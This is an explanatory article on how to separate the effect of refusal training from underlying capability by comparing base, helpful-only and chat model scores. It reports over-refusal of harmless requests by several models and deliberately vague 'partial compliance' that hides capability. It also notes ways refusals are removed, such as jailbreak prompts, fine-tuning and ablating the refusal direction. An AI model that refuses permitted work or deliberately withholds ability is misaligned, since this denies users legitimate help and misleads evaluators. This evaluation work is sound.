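# Comparing base and post-trained language models to isolate the effect of refusal training on measured capability

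## What are base and post-trained models, and why compare their scores?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they run the network over trillions of words and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It turns the base model into the chat model that a company releases, which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse.

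When a chat model scores badly on a test, it may lack the capability, or it may have learned to decline the questions. Comparing its score with that of its base model, which never went through refusal training, can help distinguish these explanations. The comparison is hard to interpret, mostly because post-training also includes other training that can change the score.

### From text prediction to a chat model

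The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has documented the whole training process for its OLMo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and computer code. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. The procedure is the same for all text, including questions.

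A much shorter stage followed, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer material. The team included instructions and worked reasoning in this stage to prepare the model for post-training. A last stage added long documents. Only the model that has completed all three stages is called OLMo 3 Base. So a base model of this generation has already trained on a fair number of requests followed by helpful replies before any post-training.

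Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on requests paired with good answers and learns to produce the answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used roughly 940,000 prompts for this stage. It describes the same institute's post-training recipe, applied to base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family.

Preference training comes next. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common method in the open recipes, each training item has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. This stage can improve a model's capability as well as its manners. For OLMo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger's team chose pairs in which one answer was clearly more competent than the other. Further instruction tuning on the stronger answers alone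 had made the model worse, but contrasting them with weak answers improved it.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model responds to prompts for which a program can check the response, such as a sum or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. Each correct response gets a fixed reward and the rest get none. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded responses more likely.

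In these recipes, the developers mix refusal training into the other stages rather than giving it its own. In Tülu 3, about 12% of the instruction-tuning prompts and 15% of the preference prompts belong to the category "safety and non-compliance", which covers harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and requests outside the model's scope. The share is about 4% in the instruction tuning of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its preference data draws on the same three safety collections.

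Refusals also change from one training stage to the next. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put survey questions on sensitive social topics to each checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. It refused 9.3% of them after instruction tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's score on its developers' average of six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5, though the
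 second drop may be noise. These results don't contradict each other, because the two measures are too different. Neither model family has a checkpoint that includes everything except refusal training.

Other developers order the work differently. Post-training for Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, puts reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a further alignment stage. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model, one whose 501 billion weights anyone can download. The report describes experts that Reflection trains separately and then merges, and a round of reinforcement learning specifically for safety.

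### One question, two models

Suppose someone types only "How long should I boil an egg?" A chat model will probably reply that six or seven minutes gives a soft yolk and ten or more a hard one. A base model may instead continue with more questions, such as "How do I stop the shell from cracking? How can I tell whether an egg is fresh?" These don't help the user, but they are a good prediction of the text that follows, because on the web such a line often appears in a list of questions.

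Yet the base model may well have the information. If the prompt shows three other kitchen questions, each with a short answer, before the one about the egg, the most likely continuation is an answer. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt. A base model's score therefore depends heavily on how the tester asks. The comparison is meant to measure underlying capability, which is the score the weights could reach with good prompting and no refusals. Neither model's raw score measures this directly.

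### How testers grade the answers

The most natural method is to let the model write an answer and check it. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "It's Canberra", a program finds the word "Canberra" and marks the answer correct. The score depends on more than what the model knows. Lambert and colleagues trace many of the lowest scores in their comparison of chat models to replies that broke the expected format or repeated themselves. A refusal contains no answer, so it normally scores zero.

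Log-likelihood scoring avoids the written answer. The tester reads off the probability that the model gives to each listed option: if "Canberra" gets 70% and "Sydney" 20%, the model has the question right, though it has written nothing. For small models, Ettinger and colleagues use a variant without options. They take the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer and divide it by the answer's length in bytes:

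score = −log p(answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

A lower value is better, and the division keeps long answers from looking worse merely for being long.

Log-likelihood scoring cannot select a refusal as the model's answer, because "I can't help with that" is not among the options. This makes the method attractive for comparing a base model with a chat model, although post-training can also change the probabilities of the options. The method requires access to those probabilities, which outsiders often lack. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) could inspect the answer probabilities of open-weight models directly. For closed models, they had to ask the same question many times and count the replies, which provides no estimate if the model refuses every time.

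Where the model writes its answers, testers often allow it several attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct: if a model gets ten tries at each of 100 problems and solves 84 of them at least once, its pass@10 is 84%. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a given problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this comes to about 65%. A model that declines nine times in ten and is right whenever it answers also has p = 0.1, so its pass@1 and pass@10 match those of a model that always tries and succeeds one time in ten. Extra attempts therefore do not distinguish the two models.

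### Refusal or inability?

This confusion can be large in cybersecurity tests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks built from known software flaws. In each task, the model must explain a flaw, then demonstrate that it exists, and finally turn it into a working attack. Security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker, and the team used these ratings to sort requests into safe and risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request and 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused and completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the team could verify.

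The five closed models' scores of zero on the risky requests measure their willingness to comply, not their skill. Some scoring rules make refusals look like a lack of skill. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) covers runs of Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the first detected refusal ends the attempt. It reports the refusal rate separately but still counts refused attempts as failures in the pass@1 figure.

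Mistaking refusal for inability understates risk, because refusals can fail later. Users find prompts that get around them, a little further training can remove them, and thieves may obtain a copy of the weights from before the safeguards were added. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to test models both with and without their safety measures. They compare two chat models that refuse every dangerous request, only one of which would be able to fulfill such requests if it didn't refuse. Testing for refusals can't distinguish the two models. Bowen and colleagues consider the incapable model likely safe even as an open-weight release, but think the capable one should at most be available through an interface that its developer controls.

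Once people know that refusals depress scores, they can make the opposite error, which gets less attention, and explain away any bad score as a refusal. Suppose a chat model faces 100 questions, answers 30 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 40. Had it tried to answer those 40, its score could have been anywhere from 30, if it got them all wrong, to 70, if it got them all right. A developer who wants to advertise a strong model, or a critic who wants to warn of a dangerous one, can point to the 70, and the chat model's written answers don't show how many of the 40 it would have got right.

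A base model is the same network as the chat model before it was trained to refuse, although base models do sometimes refuse. The two models also differ by everything else done in post-training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model scores 40.0 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the final reasoning model built on it scores 95.1. The developers ran the two models on different test suites, so the gap is not a clean measurement, but refusals can only lower a score, so they can't explain a 55-point rise. On a test with dangerous content, other post-training could raise the score while refusals lower it, and the two effects would partly cancel out. The difference between the models' scores would then not show how much refusal training alone changed the result.

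A third kind of model, the helpful-only model, would help because it has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. As Bowen and colleagues point out, developers who train for helpfulness and refusal together may have no such version and must make one specially for the test. Testers also need to check that a model labelled as free of refusals doesn't still refuse. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", yet the models kept refusing, which left their real capability unclear. Refusals may also come from a separate filter that sits between the user and the model and is not part of the model's weights. Testers have to switch off this filter or account for it before they can learn anything about refusal training from a comparison with the base model.

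### Who publishes the checkpoints

Only a few model families include public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The table uses the release lists in *Tülu 3* and *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that compares models before and after post-training.

| Model | Base model | Published post-training checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think (reasoning) | OLMo 3 7B Base | SFT, DPO, final |
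| OLMo 3 7B Instruct (conversation) | OLMo 3 7B Base | SFT, DPO, final |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | OLMo 3 7B Base | reinforcement learning only |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B Base | SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3 8B and 70B | Meta's Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, final |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B Base | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B Base | final only |

OLMo 3 is the most useful of these for this question, because three lines of post-training start from the same base model. One of them, RL-Zero, skips instruction tuning and DPO, so it also skips the safety prompts in those stages. The training data is public, so a researcher can look up what a given checkpoint was trained on. The older OLMo 2 family is equally open and, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), includes thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

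More often, developers release a base model and a chat model without fully describing the training between them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) encountered this problem with the official chat versions of several open-weight models. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Its developer has not disclosed the alignment data, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training made it so permissive. For that reason, the study mainly starts from base models and adds its own refusal training. But the base model can also be unavailable, as with Qwen 3 32B, for which Alibaba released only the chat version.

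Most leading developers don't publish base models for their flagships. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give the public access to the finished chat model, so only the developer can run the comparison on the most capable systems. Outside researchers have to use smaller open models and then argue about how far the results apply to the flagships.

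## What is mixed together in the gap between a base score and a chat score?

Suppose a tester has both checkpoints, runs the same test on each and subtracts one score from the other. The difference combines changes in three quantities, and refusal training may be responsible for only some of them. A simple model separates the quantities:

score = C × E × A

C is the model's underlying capability, measured as the share of questions it could solve. E is the share of that capability that the tester's prompt brings out, and A is the share of questions the model answers. For example, if a model that could solve 80 of 100 questions answers all of them, with a prompt that brings out three quarters of its capability, its score is C × E × A = 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 60%.

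### Capability, elicitation and willingness

Elicitation means raising E through better prompts, repeated sampling or a little extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites 2024 tests by the evaluation group METR on tasks where a model acts over many steps. On some of these tasks, changing the elicitation made a much bigger difference than changing the model version. The audit concludes that a capability claim that doesn't specify an elicitation method is a claim about one testing configuration.

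A score alone can't distinguish poor elicitation from missing capability. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis. On 222 of its questions, human graders gave Ministral 3 14B Base 2.5% of the available points and DeepSeek V3 Base 2.7%. Both models answered every question, so refusals can't explain the low scores. Their post-trained versions scored far higher, but with different prompts and output limits. The results therefore don't show whether the base models couldn't do the analysis or just didn't produce it in the form the graders wanted.

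The product formula also makes an assumption about A, that refusals are unrelated to difficulty and the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. Suppose a chat model could solve 80 of 100 questions and refuses 25. With capability and refusal rate fixed, its score still depends on which questions it refuses. If it refuses the same proportion of the questions it could solve as of those it couldn't, it loses 20 correct answers and scores 60. If it could have solved all 25, it scores 55. If the 25 include all 20 questions it would have got wrong, it scores 75.

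Refusals do cluster in practice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model refused 633 of 14,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but only 18 of 14,000 from the general-knowledge set TriviaQA. After the researchers trained it to sound warmer, the medical refusals fell to 50 and the trivia refusals rose to 80, so even training for tone can change A, and in opposite directions on different subjects. A tester can reduce the problem by applying the formula to each subject separately, although refusals may still cluster on the hard questions within a subject. A later section discusses how to interpret the score in that case.

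### Why two scores are not enough

Dividing the chat score by the base score shows how much remains unknown:

chat score / base score = (C chat / C base) × (E chat / E base) × (A chat / A base)

The two tests give us the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the product of three unknown ratios, and infinitely many combinations of them give the same result. Counting refusals gives us the ratio of the A terms, but we still can't distinguish a change in capability from a change in elicitation.

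In each of the following cases, the base model and the chat model both score 60%.

In case 1, both models have an underlying capability of 80%. The base model answers every question, but the prompt elicits only three quarters of its capability. The chat model refuses a quarter of the questions and shows its full capability on the rest.

In case 2, the capability is 60% in both models. Both show all of it and neither refuses anything.

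Case 3 uses the same base model as case 1. Its capability is 80%, and the prompt brings out three quarters of that. Refusal training has cut the chat model's capability to 60%, but the chat model shows all of it and refuses nothing.

The cases have different implications for safety. In case 1, a user who gets past the refusals has a model that scores 80%. In case 2, neither model has capability that its score misses. In case 3, the chat model has no refusals to get past, but anyone who has the base weights and prompts them well can still reach 80%.

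A helpful-only model with the same instruction tuning as the chat model helps to tell the cases apart. A later section covers how to build one. We assume here that it shows all of its capability and refuses nothing.

| Case | Base model | Chat model | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: refusals hide capability | 80% × ¾ × 1 = 60% | 80% × 1 × ¾ = 60% | 80% |
| 2: nothing has changed | 60% × 1 × 1 = 60% | 60% × 1 × 1 = 60% | 60% |
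| 3: refusal training removes capability | 80% × ¾ × 1 = 60% | 60% × 1 × 1 = 60% | 80% |

The total effect of refusal training is the helpful-only score minus the chat score, which is 20 points in cases 1 and 3 and zero in case 2. The base score is needed only to show the effect of the rest of post-training, which raised the score from 60% to 80% in cases 1 and 3 through better elicitation.

The third model alone can't distinguish case 1 from case 3, and a refusal count alone can't distinguish case 2 from case 3, where the chat model refuses nothing either way. Together they identify all three. With A as the share of questions that the chat model answers, the total effect splits into two parts:

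masking = (chat score / A) − chat score

real loss = helpful-only score − (chat score / A)

Masking is the part of the drop that comes from the chat model withholding answers it could have given correctly. In case 1, the chat model gets 60 of its 75 answered questions right, which is 80%, so masking accounts for all 20 points. In case 3, the chat model answers everything and gets 60% right, so all 20 points are real loss.

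In practice, the gap is more likely to be a mixture of masking and real loss. If the helpful-only model scores 80% and the chat model refuses 10% of the questions and scores 60%, the chat model gets 66.7% of its answered questions right. Masking is then 6.7 points and real loss is 13.3. The split depends on the order of the calculation because the score is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those questions. Applying the 10% refusal rate to the original 80% first gives 8 points of masking and 12 of real loss. The difference is small here, but a careful study would state which order it used.

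Dividing by A leaves C × E, so the "real loss" also includes any change in how well the prompt works on the chat model. If refusal training made a model ramble or ignore the answer format, that would show up as lost capability. A better prompt might recover those points, so they shouldn't count as lost until someone has tried one.

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses this kind of before-and-after comparison to define the safety tax on reasoning, which is the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall. Its "base" model is a reasoning model that hasn't yet had safety training, so it corresponds to the helpful-only model here, not to a pretrained base model. The tax measures the total effect, so if the safety-trained model refused some harmless maths problems, those refusals would count towards it along with any real loss of capability. *Safety Tax* (2025) provides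 some evidence for case 3, since safety training lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks, but that result alone doesn't establish that the capability was gone.

### Answers that are neither refusals nor full attempts

The split depends on an accurate value for A, which testers usually estimate by searching outputs for stock phrases. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) counts an output as a refusal if it begins with one of about twenty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". One of the phrases is "I don't", so an honest "I don't know" would also count as a refusal.

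A vague answer causes the opposite error. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to different kinds of refusal, calls this partial compliance, meaning a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous or incomplete. It contains no apology or "I cannot", so a phrase search records it as an attempt, and the grader marks it wrong because the required details are missing.

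Some developers now train for limited answers on purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that offers alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives high-level guidance without the operational detail. During reinforcement learning, each response earns

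reward = helpfulness × safety

with both terms between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the safety policy earns nothing, however useful it is. General advice can earn a good reward, because helpfulness includes pointing the user to safer alternatives. In one example, a user asks for the specifications of a circuit to ignite fireworks. OpenAI's earlier o3 model supplied figures. GPT-5 withheld them, referred the user to industry standards and offered to draw up a circuit template without numbers. That reply opens with "Sorry—I can't help", which a strict comparison of the first words with a list containing "I'm sorry" and "I can't" could miss. Other safe-completions may contain no such phrase anywhere.

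Suppose the chat model in case 1 gave vague answers to the 25 questions instead of refusing them. It would still score 60%, but the refusal count would be zero. The formulas would give 20 points of real loss and no masking, as in case 3, although the weights could still reach 80%. A developer that replaced refusals with safe-completions could seem to have removed a dangerous capability when it had only changed how the model withholds it.

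Graded scoring helps somewhat. Yuan and colleagues rate the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice with no direct value for the task, 3 for a partial answer and 4 for a full one. A tester using a scale like this would notice many 2s and 3s where a phrase search found no refusals. But a model may also give a thin answer because it doesn't know any more, and the text often looks the same either way. Comparing the answer with the helpful-only model's can't distinguish withholding from lost capability, since both would make the chat model's answer thinner. The tester has to try to get the missing detail out of the chat model by other means.

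### The GPT-4 exam comparison of 2023

The best-known comparison of a leading model before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection on the GPT-4 base model and on the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases rewards on people's judgements of answers. This training included rewards for refusing harmful requests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, so OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

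The method suited a base model well because each prompt contained example questions with worked explanations and answers, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. This should bring E close to 1 for both models. Exams in chemistry or art history are also unlikely to trigger refusals, so A was probably close to 1 as well, although the report has no refusal count for them. The near-zero difference is therefore decent evidence that post-training in 2023 barely changed GPT-4's exam knowledge. It is very weak evidence about how refusal training would affect scores on dangerous questions, because the exams included hardly any.

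OpenAI warned against extending the comparison to free-response questions. It gave those to the model as plain requests, which it thought probably favoured a model trained to follow instructions. Many tests of dangerous capability require written answers or working code, so the warning is more relevant to them than the reassuring average is.

Nor was the average the same as no change. Scores on the individual exams moved in both directions:

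| Exam (multiple choice) | Questions | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| USNCO chemistry | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Of the 28 exam scores, 13 rose and 15 fell after post-training, and the average change was about 5.5 points in either direction. Which model scores higher overall depends on how the exams are weighted. OpenAI's average gives a 25-question mathematics contest the same weight as a 1,080-question medical test. If every question counts equally, the base model leads by about 7 correct answers out of roughly 3,300.

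The changes on single exams are weak evidence, however. GPT-4's score rose by seven questions in USNCO chemistry and fell by three in SAT Math. If we treat the two runs as independent, the difference between two scores on a 60-question test has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so most of these changes could be chance. The table can neither show nor rule out that post-training improved GPT-4's chemistry and damaged its economics.

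A better test tracks each question separately. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts the questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, and the reverse. If 10 questions in 100 flip each way, the average doesn't change. Guessing also produces flips. When two models both guess on yes-or-no questions, a quarter of the answers will go from right to wrong and another quarter from wrong to right, so the method subtracts the number of flips expected from chance.

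They applied it to nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning brought substantial gains in mathematics and low to moderate losses overall, concentrated in questions about culture and general knowledge. An average over all subjects would have combined these gains and losses. Even a count of flips measures C × E, though, and Harmon and colleagues caution that the model may still have a lost answer that the prompt no longer brings out.

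Post-training also changed GPT-4 in ways that exam accuracy doesn't measure. Beforehand, the probability the model gave to an answer usually matched how often answers with that probability were right, but the match was much worse afterwards. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose considerably.

### Why the result is a poor guide to current models

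Post-training now adds much more to a model's capability than it did for GPT-4. Harmon and colleagues describe it as the dominant source of capability gains in modern language models.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the clearest example of a score changing without refusal training. The company DeepSeek took its V3 base model, skipped instruction tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Whether the 62-point gain is new capability or better elicitation is disputed, but in both cases the base score greatly underestimated what the post-trained model would score without refusals.

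On GPT-4's exams, a tester could reasonably have used the base model as a stand-in for a chat model that never refused. Today, the same shortcut could miss nearly all of the effect of refusal training. Suppose a base model scores 20% on a test of dangerous knowledge, the rest of post-training would raise that to 80%, and refusal training makes the chat model decline three quarters of the questions. The chat model then scores 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, the same as the base model, even though refusals lowered its score by 60 points.

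## Do base models refuse?

Many base models decline some harmful requests even without refusal training, and at least one declines nearly all of them. The calculations so far rely on the assumption that the base model answers every question, which doesn't hold for these models.

### Refusal rates before post-training

In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models and to the chat models built on them. The pairs came from the Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 families and had between 0.5 billion and 9 billion weights. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

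The 48% figure is rough. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and they expected this to miss some refusals because base models word them less predictably. They also tested only three models, and the prompts differed between them. The Qwen base model worked with its chat version's format, which marks where the user's request ends and the assistant's reply begins. Given its own chat version's format, the Gemma base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so the researchers modified the format. They warned against relying on the exact rates because small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output.

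Later measurements vary even more. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 21% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones, so its refusals weren't random. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) gives rates for three base models on 200 direct harmful requests, and *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) follows an OLMo model through its post-training stages.

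| Base model | Harmful requests | Refusal rate of base model | Refusal rate after post-training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 (average) | 100 | 48% | 90% | 2024 experiment |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 21% | 98% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Qwen | 200 | 97.5% | – | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Llama | 200 | 47.5% | – | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
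| Ministral | 200 | 29.5% | – | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| OLMo | 60 | low | nearly 100% | *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* |

The tests used different requests and prompts, so the table can't be used to rank the model families. But it shows that testers can't assume a base model never refuses. The Qwen base model refused about as often as a typical chat model, so comparing it with its chat version would reveal almost nothing about refusal training.

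### Why some studies find few refusals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) state in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that base models do not refuse harmful requests. They reason that a base model given a question will probably write another question. They tested refusal only in chat models, so the claim rests on reasoning about how base models work, not on a measured refusal rate.

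The argument is plausible for a bare question, like the one about boiling an egg. It is much weaker when the prompt labels the speakers as user and assistant. The likely continuation is then an assistant's reply, and a refusal is one of the likelier replies to a harmful request.

The refusal rate of Pythia, an older open base model with 12 billion weights, depended heavily on the prompt. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt opened with a sentence describing a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them. The added sentence only makes clearer what kind of document the model is continuing, without mentioning safety.

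The type of question also matters. Zahraei and colleagues put survey questions about values to 26 models, only three of them base models, and write that the base models barely refuse. The questions ask for a rating on a scale, for example of how important family is, and people seldom answer such questions by saying they can't help. A text predictor should therefore be less likely to produce a refusal there than after a request for bomb-making instructions.

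However, the base version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 in that study refused 20.5% of the most sensitive questions, more than the 9.3% it refused after instruction tuning. Some of these may not be real refusals. The team used a language model to label responses that declined to give a rating, and when human reviewers checked 500 of the labelled refusals from across all the models, 27% contained an answer. An off-topic response from a base model could also be labelled a refusal if it gave no number. Instruction tuning may therefore have removed refusals, or it may only have taught the model to answer in the expected form.

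Arditi's team and the 2024 experimenters could both be right about the same base model, because its refusal rate depends on the prompt. The rate that matters for a comparison is the one measured with the prompt that produced the capability score.

### Refusals that sound like ignorance

The LLaMA 1 base model refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to do what the user wanted. The researchers called these "incompetent refusals", and many of Pythia's refusals were of the same kind. Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, instead explained at length why the request was wrong.

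When a base model replies "I don't know how to do that", the reply is hard to score. It may be true, or the model may be reproducing a sentence that many people have written online, even though it would assign the correct answer a high probability if the tester asked differently. A phrase search could count both kinds of reply as refusals, and a tester who then corrects for refusals would credit the model with knowledge it may not have. Counting both as wrong answers would miss knowledge the model may have. Log-likelihood scoring avoids the problem when the question has a fixed set of answers.

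LLaMA 1 was also a fairly weak model that sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering it. Some of its odd refusals may reflect poor text prediction more than a learned habit of refusing.

### Where the refusals come from

The simplest explanation is that people often refuse requests in text. "Sorry, I can't help with that" appears all over the web, and a character described as a polite assistant is more likely to write it than one described as a villain's henchman. This explanation doesn't depend on safety training or on chatbot text in the training data. The web pages in LLaMA 1's training data all date from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Pythia's data is older still.

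Later base models were probably also trained on transcripts of chatbots refusing requests. In the 2024 experiment, the refusals of the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models often resembled a chat model's, while LLaMA 1's did not. The newer models may have learned the wording from chatbot transcripts, but LLaMA 1 was also less capable, which could explain the difference instead.

Developers can add refusals more directly, intentionally or not. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes mixing instruction data into pretraining and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the training text. If those models refused anything, the refusals could have ended up in the next model's pretraining data. The Allen Institute also added instructions late in OLMo 3's pretraining, and such practices have blurred the boundary between base and post-trained models.

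Filtering pretraining data may also lead base models to refuse. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. If a filter removes conversations in which someone helps with a harmful request but keeps those in which someone declines, refusals make up a larger share of what remains. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests that either filtering or safety examples in the pretraining data caused the high refusal rates it reports. Neither explanation has direct experimental support for those models.

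It is also unclear whether post-training strengthens a base model's refusals or replaces them with something new. Researchers study this through the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Removing this direction from a chat model's activity usually stops the model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests already push a base model's activity along the direction taken from its chat version. In the 2024 experiment, removing the direction also stopped refusals in the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models, which suggests that their post-training built on a mechanism the base models already had.

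*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports a different result for Llama 3.1. Removing the chat model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from the chat model left them at 95%. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) argues that post-training creates the refusal mechanism from scratch. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the similarity between the base model's nearest equivalent and the eventual refusal direction stayed at about 0.14 to 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The mechanism's origin may well differ between model families, but it matters less for comparing scores than how many questions each model declined.

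### Refusals that developers put into pretraining

Some researchers now deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on web text they had rated for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful passages to explain the risks while keeping the facts. They turned the worst passages, rated 4 or 5, into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then used these conversations to produce articles with a moral lesson.

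In the refusal conversations, the team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations such as student and teacher. A base model trained on these conversations may refuse even if the tester removes every sign of a chat assistant from the prompt.

Base models don't reliably follow requests, so Maini's team tested them by converting harmful requests into unfinished texts and counting how often the model completed them unsafely. The rate was 44.1% after ordinary pretraining and 28.8% after safety pretraining. It fell to 11.6% when the team also filtered the text as the model generated it. They had inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining, and this method discards the half of the candidate continuations that are most likely to lead to the tag. The weights are the same with and without the filtering, so a tester needs to know both the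 checkpoint and how the developer generates text from it.

These percentages count unsafe completions, and a safe completion isn't necessarily a refusal, since the model may have changed the subject or written something harmless. But safety pretraining barely changed scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests, and the rewritten passages preserved factual content by design. If SafeLM's base model did badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, withholding would be a plausible explanation.

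The same results show that safety pretraining can shrink the apparent effect of post-training. After the same kind of instruction tuning, which included safety examples, the ordinary version of the model complied with 1.6% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained version with 0.7%. From base to post-trained model, unsafe responses fell by 42.5 percentage points in the ordinary version and 28.1 in the safety-pretrained one. The second drop was smaller because post-training had less left to do, so crediting the whole drop to post-training in each case would wrongly suggest that it worked much less well on the second model. The sizes of the drops are only indicative, because the tests before and after instruction tuning used different prompts.

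Maini's team also tested filtering alone. They trained a model on only the safest text, gave it the same instruction tuning, and then trained it further on harmless maths problems, which often weakens refusals. This model gave unsafe responses to 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text. Adding the rewritten passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding the refusal conversations lowered it to 25.1%. This counts against the idea that filtering alone makes models refuse, but it provides little direct evidence about the base model because the rates were measured after post-training.

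Researchers disagree about whether safety pretraining also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Maini's team found no such effect on 300 harmless requests that sound alarming, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Safe Data* that SafeLM does over-refuse.

Li's team used another method to train models of the same size. They split the pretraining text into short segments, used a small classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", and inserted the label after the segment. Each "Unsafe" label comes with a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop writing once its own output becomes unsafe. This reduced the base model's rate of unsafe completions from 9.89% to under 3%. A search for refusal phrases would miss an answer that breaks off halfway, just as it would miss a deliberately vague one.

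### Knowledge that the base model never had

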